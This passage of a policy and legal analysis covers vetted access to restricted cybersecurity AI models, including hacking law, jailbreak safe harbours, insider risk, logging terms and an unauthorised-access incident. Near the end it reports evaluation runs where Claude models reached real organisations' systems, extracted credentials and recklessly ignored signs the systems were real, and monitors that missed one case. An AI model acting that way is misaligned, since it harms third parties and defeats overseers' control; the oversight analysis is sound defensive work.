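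The prohibited category includes some activities that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly practise, such as evading detection software to test whether it works. Anthropic prohibits them because attackers gain far more from a model's help than defenders do.

In the high-risk category, Anthropic distinguishes proper from harmful use by who is asking and whether anyone has authorised the job, rather than by the task alone, because security professionals routinely imitate attackers. Those are roughly the first three of the four questions above. A classifier can't answer any of them by reading a request, because someone can type "my employer has approved this test" whether or not it is true.

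Anthropic's verification programme is meant to settle whether a use is misuse before the request arrives. In-house teams that want help with penetration testing and exploits must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic still refuses some requests from every member, including requests for help with extortion or denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it) and any request that states a malicious intention.

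The line between low and high risk also changes over time. Anthropic judges the risk of a search for flaws by whether other widely available models could find the same flaws. An employee's request for a search could be high risk in June and the same request low risk in December because a competitor released a better model in between.

Amazon's researchers seem to have obtained answers from three of the categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use. But the code that demonstrated an exploit looks like exploit development, which Anthropic lists as high-risk. Anthropic nevertheless described Amazon's result as routine defensive work. It defined the categories after seeing Amazon's report, when it had an interest in making the result look minor.

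### Applying the questions to Amazon's tests

Amazon's researchers evidently had access to both Fable 5 and Mythos. But nobody outside the companies can say exactly what the researchers were permitted to do without knowing which account or agreement they used.

If Amazon's employees were working under its Glasswing membership, searching open-source code for flaws was close to what Anthropic had asked members to do. Deliberately testing whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold is a different task. Anthropic's current usage policy would require its prior authorisation for an attempt to jailbreak the model, and neither company has said whether Amazon had it. That policy took effect five months after the tests, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the terms of most leading developers, including Anthropic, prohibited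 jailbreaks.

It isn't clear that the researchers bypassed anything. If Katie Moussouris of Luta Security is right that what they did was not a jailbreak, a rule against jailbreaking may not apply. People who think the finding was trivial therefore have a harder time arguing that Amazon broke the rules by making it.

The code raises fewer difficulties. According to Moussouris, the researchers used only open-source and specially written programs, so they didn't need to attack anyone's live system. Amazon reported the results to Anthropic, and Andy Jassy reported them to the government. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon also used the findings to improve its own models, and any contract terms on sharing such findings with officials aren't public either.

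The known facts don't suggest unauthorised access or malicious use. The tests were probably either authorised or outside the permitted purpose, but the documents needed to tell which it was are private.

### Van Buren and the limits of hacking law

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the law is unlikely in most cases to cover an employee who knowingly uses a company's AI access for a forbidden purpose.

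Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a licence plate database. An acquaintance who was secretly helping the FBI offered him about $5,000 to run a search that would supposedly reveal whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran it, knowing that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

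The Act applies to people who access a computer without authorisation and to people who exceed the access they have. It defines exceeding authorised access as using a permitted login to get information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Much of the case concerned the word "so". Government lawyers read it as covering any explicit limit on the circumstances in which the person may get the information, including a workplace rule about purpose. On their reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting but commit a crime by opening the same folder to write a job application to a competitor.

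The majority held that "so" refers only to getting information by using a computer that one may access. The test is whether the folder was open to the employee. The justices called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and applied it both to outsiders who break in and to insiders who enter a closed area. The records Van Buren looked up were open to him, so his motive didn't make the search a crime under this provision. The majority added that the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on a work computer against an employer's rules.

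An engineer with a valid Mythos account who uses it for a forbidden task is in much the same position as Van Buren. The developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract, and the employer can dismiss the engineer. But the developer would probably struggle to win damages under the CFAA, which defines damage and loss in terms of harm to data and computer systems. The Court thought these definitions were a poor fit for the misuse of information that an employee is allowed to see.

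An engineer with a valid login to the model can still commit other offences, such as extortion or fraud. The CFAA also applies if the engineer uses the model to break into a hospital's network, because the hospital never gave the engineer access.

In a footnote, the Court's majority left open whether only technical barriers count as a closed gate or whether limits in contracts and policies can count too. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose brief the majority cited, found this puzzling in a case about a workplace policy (*The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, 2021). He thinks courts will have to separate real barriers from "speed bumps", and favours a test based on authentication, such as a password check. Under that test, the friends who borrow a contractor's login may be in more legal danger than an engineer who misuses a valid one, because they have passed a password check with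 credentials that the developer never gave them.

It is harder to tell whether a safety classifier limits access. The classifier blocks some requests from a user who has already logged in, but the same user may get an answer by asking differently. A court might treat it as a closed gate or as an obstacle that only slows the user down, and *Van Buren* doesn't settle the question.

The footnote may matter more to partners than to the public. The Disruptive Competition Project suggested that limits in employment terms or commercial agreements, which partners usually have, could still bind insiders, while outsiders would probably face liability only for crossing a technical barrier. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that a letter ordering someone to stay out should have the same legal force as a password, and *Van Buren* leaves room for that argument. If a court accepted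 it, a developer could turn a breach of contract into a possible crime by writing to the employee.

### Good-faith research and the Justice Department

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice reduced the risk for researchers by directing federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It also said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a charge. In a passage quoted by SC Media, the department said that, with a narrow exception, it would no longer bring cases on the theory that a contract or policy limited a person's access to a file or account. That covers much of what the Supreme Court's footnote left open, though a later administration could change the policy.

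Under the policy, a person acts in good faith only if they access a computer "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make the product or its users safer. Finding flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

The word "solely" could be a problem for a partner that is also a competitor, because its researchers may want both to protect its customers and to learn something useful for its own model. Independent academics seldom have to explain such a second motive.

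The policy may also leave out much AI testing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It was written for security flaws, and a model that gives a biased or dangerous answer may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. The law firm Jenner & Block questioned how much the policy would change the department's approach even in ordinary cases. The policy governs only federal criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a developer from suing a researcher or closing their account.

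### Safe harbours for testing AI

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two for AI research in March 2024. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers and would waive any terms that forbid their work. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would let them appeal if it did.

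In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across other people's data. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Their evidence came from their own experience and informal discussions, so it can't show how common suspensions were, and it leaves out researchers who were too worried to begin.

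Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for others, announced a standard AI safe harbour that its customers can adopt, covering attempts to get past a model's safety measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, proposed similar protection for auditors and noted that developers could offer much of it by contract without waiting for a new law.

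Developers' reporting rules are still weakest on jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, reviewed these rules in August. They reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers did not have that option in June.

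The usual objection to a safe harbour is that it can shelter bad actors. A thief caught probing a model could claim to be a researcher, and the developer's own commitment would prevent it from acting. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which someone can examine afterwards. A person who sold the flaw or never reported it would not meet the conditions and could still be sued, and criminal law would still apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* also rejects blanket immunity and would withhold protection from anyone who misused sensitive information.

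This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less well for decisions about accounts. A developer that leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates may be letting an attacker collect further dangerous answers, and a later finding of bad faith can't undo that. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part of the technical safe harbour.

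Companies also disagree about who should decide whether someone acted in good faith. In a published version of its bug bounty terms, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide this, though it generally presumes good faith if researchers follow the rules. HackerOne thinks the company shouldn't decide alone, and that the two sides should turn to common security practice if they can't agree. A developer has an incentive to doubt the good faith of someone who has just embarrassed it, especially if that person works for a competitor.

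Longpre and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by moving some of the checking to other institutions. Universities and nonprofits would choose their own researchers and give them access through the institution's API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. The developer could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. A partner company could accept the same responsibility for its employees, but it would need to know which of them had sent each request.

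## Controlling access for individuals inside a vetted company

A developer that vets a partner mostly checks the company and lets it choose which employees get access. Anthropic takes one application per organisation for its Cyber Verification Program. Once it approves the organisation, an administrator there decides which employees can use the models, and Anthropic may know little about them. Some will change jobs or lend a password to a colleague. Even a company with an excellent security record can employ someone who would sell a software flaw to a criminal.

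### The Mythos access incident of April 2026

Members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on April 21, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter who feared reprisals.

The forum was a Discord channel where members collected information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and guessed where the model was hosted, using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, said the group needed only "a contractor,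 a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access. How members used the model is less certain, because that account comes from an anonymous source, who said they used it regularly but not for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group described its motive as curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reported that members avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Both may be true, but people who avoid hacking only because they fear detection could still start later.

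Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic's statement to reporters mentioned only Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, and it isn't clear whether the company knew about the group before Bloomberg asked.

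The group came in through a contractor with a different job, so better vetting of the Glasswing members would not have prevented this incident. Nobody at the contractor needed to intend harm, either. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have reached the model, but the incident is not evidence of that.

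### How the Glasswing list grew

In April, the approved companies were the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 others. On June 2, Anthropic added roughly 150 more, based in over 15 countries and including operators of power, water and hospital systems. Each new company first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced security tools.

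Herrera and Nolan wrote that Anthropic had given the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Citing The Washington Post, they reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The total is close to the 150 that Anthropic announced, but it is unclear from the reports whether these are the same organisations.

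One addition was the foreign telecommunications company that Anthropic cut off at the government's request because officials suspected it had ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier.

SK Telecom denied the allegation in a statement, saying that the anonymous sources' claims were unconfirmed and that nobody had grounds for connecting it to China (The Asia Business Daily, *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*). The wider SK Group has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009 (The Decoder, *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*). Many multinational companies have similar interests, and officials have not published any evidence of a closer tie.

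The dates are also confusing. Tom's Hardware reported that SK Telecom joined in early June and lost access days before the June 12 shutdown. But in a June 18 article, Herrera and Nolan cited a source close to Anthropic who said the request to cut off a telecommunications company had come several weeks earlier.

SK Telecom was an investor as well as a vetted customer. Telecompaper's *SKT makes additional investment in Anthropic to support AI collaboration* reported that SK Telecom's chief executive disclosed a further investment on June 10, at about the time the company was losing access to Mythos. None of these reports accuses a particular SK Telecom employee of wrongdoing. Officials objected to the company's supposed connections, and all of its staff lost access to the model.

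Anthropic may now refuse an application if someone could divert the model's capabilities from the organisation, or if the law where the organisation operates could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These checks can exclude a risky company, but they do little to assess the individual engineers at a company that passes.

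### An illustrative calculation

The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them will turn malicious. If *n* users each have a yearly chance *p* of turning malicious, the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has published a measured rate for approved users, so the inputs here are made up. Suppose that 150 organisations each give access to 40 people, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance of at least one case among these 6,000 users is about 45% a year.

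| Users at each of 150 organisations | Yearly chance per user | Chance of at least one case in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| 25 | 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| 75 | 1 in 10,000 | 68% |
| 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 25 | 1 in 100,000 | 4% |

The results are for a single year. Over five years, the 45% becomes about 95% and the 6% becomes about 26%.

Limiting the number of accounts reduces *n*, the number of users, as does removing people who leave. Background checks are meant to reduce *p*, the chance that any one user is malicious, and so is making users aware that a manager can trace each request to a person. Other controls, such as safeguards and supervision, make it harder for a malicious user to do damage without changing *n* or *p*. If they stopped nine out of ten malicious users, the chance of at least one successful case would fall from 45% to about 6%, the same reduction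 as dividing *p* by ten.

The formula treats users as independent and equally risky. But a foreign intelligence service might recruit several people at one company, and a senior engineer with wide access could do more harm than a junior one. The formula also leaves out careless people, who are probably much more common than malicious ones. If each of the 6,000 users had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of sharing a login, there would be six cases a year on average, and a year without any would be very unlikely. On those assumptions, Lindner was right that a leak was bound to happen.

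### The current access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI run tiered trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users more help with security work than the public gets. Anthropic's programme now includes Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest restricted model. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak Access.

| Tier | Main purpose | Who can apply | Limit on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
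| Anthropic Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Code review, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | Approved users; no number given |
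| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Approved users; no number given |

Specialized Access is the tier that took in the Glasswing members. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for it with the US government.

Higher tiers also require more proof. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must name its leader, estimate its size and show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Its company must declare that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections, among other measures. Anthropic relies on this declaration, so a company that exaggerates its controls may be granted access.

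### Named accounts and hardware keys

Named accounts give each person their own login, so an administrator can remove one person's access without affecting anyone else's. Under OpenAI's terms for participants, OpenAI approves specific user IDs, and the customer may give access only to staff with a valid need. The customer may not share credentials with third parties and must notify OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use. The customer is also responsible for everything done with the approved credentials, which gives it a financial reason to be careful.

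According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a customer that exceeds its user limit loses access in every assigned workspace until it is back under the limit. A workspace is a separate area of a company's account with its own users and settings. Administrators count towards the limit. In Red Team and Specialized Access, a company can add only members of the team named in its application.

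Named accounts don't work as well when software sends the requests. An API key usually belongs to a project, so several engineers may run programs that use the same key. The developer then sees which project sent a request, but only the partner's own records can show which engineer was responsible for it.

Thieves can also steal keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. That case involved Claude's ordinary models. A rule that keys must expire after seven days would have shortened the misuse, unless the thieves could have stolen the replacement too. Anthropic applies such a rule to Defense Access, but from December 15, 2026, it will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require temporary credentials that customers' systems obtain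 when needed.

The best protection people have against stolen passwords is a hardware key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. It responds only to the genuine website, so a password typed into a fake login page isn't enough to let a thief in. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak Blue to have at least one, and turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message. Organisations follow separate rules, and those in Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, so employees reach the model through their company login.

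A hardware key does not stop its rightful owner from misusing the model. It might have made the April incident harder to carry out, because a contractor can't share a physical device online as easily as a password. But a willing contractor could still have typed the other members' requests for them.

### Limits by project and target

A company can limit access to one project, so that an employee who has Mythos for testing the payments system cannot use it elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the extra capabilities start switched off, and an administrator turns them on for particular roles or projects. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted cybersecurity model, must connect from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key does not work from a criminal's own computer.

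Both developers also limit targets to systems that users own or have permission to test, but a model cannot reliably determine who owns a piece of code. A partner can enforce part of this rule by running the model in a closed environment that connects only to approved test machines. An employee could still copy a supplier's program into that environment. Target limits also do little to stop an employee who wants to attack the employer, whose systems are on the approved list.

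Developers can reduce the risk further by withholding direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested repair or a security alert. Customers can't ask for an exploit because they can't enter prompts. Anthropic considers this much less risky than letting people use the model directly. The results can still be sensitive, since an employee could sell a list of unrepaired flaws.

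### Approval by a second person

Under two-person approval, one engineer asks to run a sensitive task and a colleague has to agree before it starts. This protects against an employee acting alone and against some honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong server.

The developers' programme guides include parts of this idea but do not require it for each request. Anthropic expects in-house red teams to have advance approval, but that approval covers a whole test, so an engineer may then send hundreds of requests that no colleague sees. OpenAI tells companies to name the person who will run their first task and the person who will review it.

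The protection a second approver adds depends on who chooses that person and whether they have time to understand the request. If each of the two people independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that both were would be 1 in 100 million. That figure overstates the protection, because a malicious employee would look for a sympathetic colleague or one who approves everything without reading it.

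### Stronger safeguards for most employees

Most employees of a software company never need to write an exploit. Anthropic advises customers to reserve Red Team Access for people such as penetration testers, give Defense Access to others who do security work, and give everyone else no special access. This reduces the number of people with the most dangerous tools, and employees without special access can still use the public models to review their code and fix known problems.

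On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company cannot give it to its security staff without also giving it to its sales staff. An Enterprise plan lets the company assign access by role.

The approach also leaves the riskiest users with the fewest safeguards, because penetration testers need the same answers a criminal would want. Anthropic keeps some blocks in place for every tier, and OpenAI says it does much the same for Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

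### Nationality and background checks

The June export controls made nationality checks a practical problem for Anthropic. A partner is better placed to do these checks, since employers often have to check an employee's right to work. The partner could keep a list of eligible people and give only their accounts access to the model.

A list of employees approved by nationality would help a company obey export rules, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model, since a citizen can take a bribe as easily as a foreigner can. Nationality checks also exclude useful people, including foreign engineers who may have written the software that needs repair.

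Background checks assess individuals more directly, and Anthropic requires companies to declare that they use them for its two higher tiers. The checks can reveal a criminal record or a false work history, but not a decision someone has yet to make. A good professional record is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Anthropic's September report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. On a professional record, those payments would look like evidence of honest security work.

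### Employees who leave

Revoking access promptly when employees leave is one of the easiest controls. With single sign-on, closing a departing employee's company account should also close their access to the model. Without it, an administrator has to remember to revoke each login and key. Contractors are harder to track because they may finish work for one client while still employed by the same firm, so the firm's personnel records do not change.

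Access also has to end when someone changes jobs within a company. An engineer who moves from penetration testing to product design is still an employee, so single sign-on will keep letting them in unless somebody removes the old role from their account. Removing it on the day they move still won't recover a list of flaws they copied a month earlier.

### How often insiders misuse access

There is no publicly documented case of a partner's employee using a restricted frontier model maliciously. The April incident involved unauthorised access, but no known attack.

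Anthropic's September report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, is the best published evidence from a developer. Only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That case was illicit distillation, or copying a model through its answers, and the report's introduction doesn't say whether a partner's employee was involved. The report presents a selection of the most notable cases, so most of it can't show how common misuse is. But its section on cyber operations states more broadly that Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

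That is encouraging, but Anthropic could report only what it had detected. The record is also short. Suppose that the 6,000 users in the calculation had access for six months and that somebody would have noticed any malicious use. If 1 in 1,000 users acted maliciously each year, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%, so a clean record would be good evidence against a rate that high. At 1 in 10,000 the chance would be about 74%, and at 1 in 100,000 about 97%. A developer therefore couldn't use six months without a case to determine which of the two lower rates is closer to the truth. The period also ended before Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to more security teams in October.

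Court cases show that people in trusted security jobs sometimes commit crimes. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. According to the US Justice Department, he stole at least eight sensitive exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. Williams is an Australian citizen, so a check for citizens of hostile countries would not have flagged him. A general manager might also approve other people's access.

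Ryan Goldberg, who managed responses to cyberattacks at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who negotiated with ransomware gangs for the company DigitalMint, pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to extort American companies. Prosecutors said the two men worked with a third person in 2023 and used BlackCat, a criminal group's ransomware. Tighter control of their employers' tools would probably not have stopped them, because they got the ransomware from the criminal group. But the case is a warning about two-person approval, because people willing to commit the same crime can find each other, as these men did.

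Neither case involved a frontier model. The two cases also can't establish how often security workers do this, because nobody knows how many others did the same and escaped notice. The great majority presumably did nothing wrong. The cases make it implausible that the chance of a worker doing this is zero, but they are too little evidence to tell whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### The cost to defenders

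Defenders object that every extra check delays repairs while attackers keep working. If a bank's engineers wait two weeks for approval, a criminal using another model may find the flaw first. Fortune (2026) described the April incident as a sign of a larger problem, that AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can respond.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target time. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Approved users may also run into mistaken blocks, which Anthropic says it is still working to reduce.

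Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* gives a practitioner's view of an earlier version of the programme. Anthropic's safeguards blocked Helton's work, and Helton was approved a few days after applying. Helton thought the controls that remained after approval were more a suggestion not to write ransomware than a firm barrier. A developer's controls can therefore annoy honest users without doing much to stop dishonest ones.

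Small organisations may suffer most. A large bank can show an annual report and a long-running bug bounty, while a small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs at least two certified testers and a business registration that is at least a year old. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm waiting for approval could lose clients to a competitor that already has it.

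The objection is weaker for ordinary repairs, because anyone can use the public models to review code and patch known issues without joining a programme. Anthropic also said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. A team with hundreds of unrepaired flaws gains little from finding more. However, Mythos can help with repairs too, and testing some of those repairs requires an exploit.

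Some controls delay work more than others. Hardware keys and single sign-on take some work to set up but add only seconds to a login, and removing a leaver's account delays nobody. Two-person approval is much more likely to hold up urgent work, especially at night or in a team with only one expert. Companies often deal with this on other sensitive systems through "break-glass" access, which lets one named person act alone in an emergency and has a colleague review the work afterwards. A malicious employee could declare a false emergency, but doing so would attract attention to it.

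## Tests run by partners and who can see what happens in them

A colleague can review an emergency job the next morning only if someone kept a record of it. When a partner's employee uses a frontier model, up to four organisations may hold part of the record: the developer, the cloud host, the employee's company and, during a test, the evaluator that built the test environment.

The developer may have the prompts and answers, but it usually can't see what the employee did with the answers. The employer knows who was logged in and can watch its own machines. An evaluator can see traffic leaving its test machines. The developer may know about that traffic only from what the model wrote while it worked.

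Anthropic requires prompts and answers from its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to every version of Fable and Mythos since June, on every platform that offers them. Automated systems check the stored data. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic may keep material for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy.

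Anthropic began storing this data because some misuse can only be seen over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. A stolen login is also hard to spot without a record of how its owner normally behaves.

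| Access route | What the developer has | What the cloud host has | What the partner has | What everyone may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct access to Fable or Mythos | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days | Nothing | Login records and any logs it chose to keep | What the employee did with the answers |
| Access to Fable through a cloud platform | Prompts and answers on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but not on Amazon Bedrock | Prompts and answers on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Login records and any logs it chose to keep | Misuse by someone who switches between platforms |
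| Access with no data retention | Live classifier checks, but no stored prompts or answers | Usually billing and performance data | Only what it records itself | Misuse that extends over many sessions |
| A test environment built by a partner | Prompts and answers sent to the model | Nothing, unless the test runs on its machines | Machine settings and network traffic | A connection to the outside world that nobody intended |

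### Data terms at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon changed Bedrock's terms for Fable 5 after its researchers tested the model. The June edition of *Data retention*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), required customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, for storage of up to 30 days. Analysts at Securosis objected that without Amazon's data boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

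By late November, AWS was storing the Fable data itself, again for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review the data, and Anthropic doesn't receive it.

If Amazon's researchers used Bedrock on ordinary terms in June, Anthropic would have had their prompts and could have looked up the tests. If they repeated the tests on Bedrock today, the reviewers would be other Amazon employees, and Anthropic might learn of the tests only if Amazon chose to report them. However, Amazon's internal teams may have different terms.

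Both Google and a model's developer can notice a problem on Google Cloud. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for Fable, Mythos and several families of OpenAI models for up to 30 days. Google and the developers run automated checks on the logs, and Google employees may read flagged prompts and contact the customer. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic.

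Google has looser terms for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). The model's logs stay in the customer's environment, and Google's staff don't review them by default if the customer has a master agreement, a type of negotiated contract.

An employer may have less of a record of how its employees use an AI model than the model's supplier has. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the feature that saves a customer's requests and responses for the customer's own use is off by default. A company that never turned it on may have to ask Google for a record of what an employee typed.

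On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft handles the sale and the login, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety staff even if the customer hosts the model on Microsoft's machines. Verdict described an option under which Anthropic keeps nothing after a request is complete. That option doesn't normally cover Fable or Mythos, so the 30-day rule applies to them on Foundry too, though Anthropic has made a temporary exception for eligible customers using Fable.

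### Four incidents in one partner's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs. Four of the six attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

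All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network, and Anthropic's instructions told the model it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

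Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the developer, the evaluator and at least two of the victims had missed them, in some cases for months.

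On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search, which used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts (written records of what a model did), had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation.

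Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. By then Anthropic had notified all the affected parties.

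This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth case of the same kind, but it isn't proof, because AI reviewers can make mistakes. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had recklessly ignored strong evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote, and said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. A partner that reports a problem within days may likewise describe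 the events correctly but misjudge their cause.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. Few developers could search that many transcripts, and a small evaluator almost certainly couldn't. A company that keeps poor records may therefore have to report fewer incidents than a careful one.

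### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

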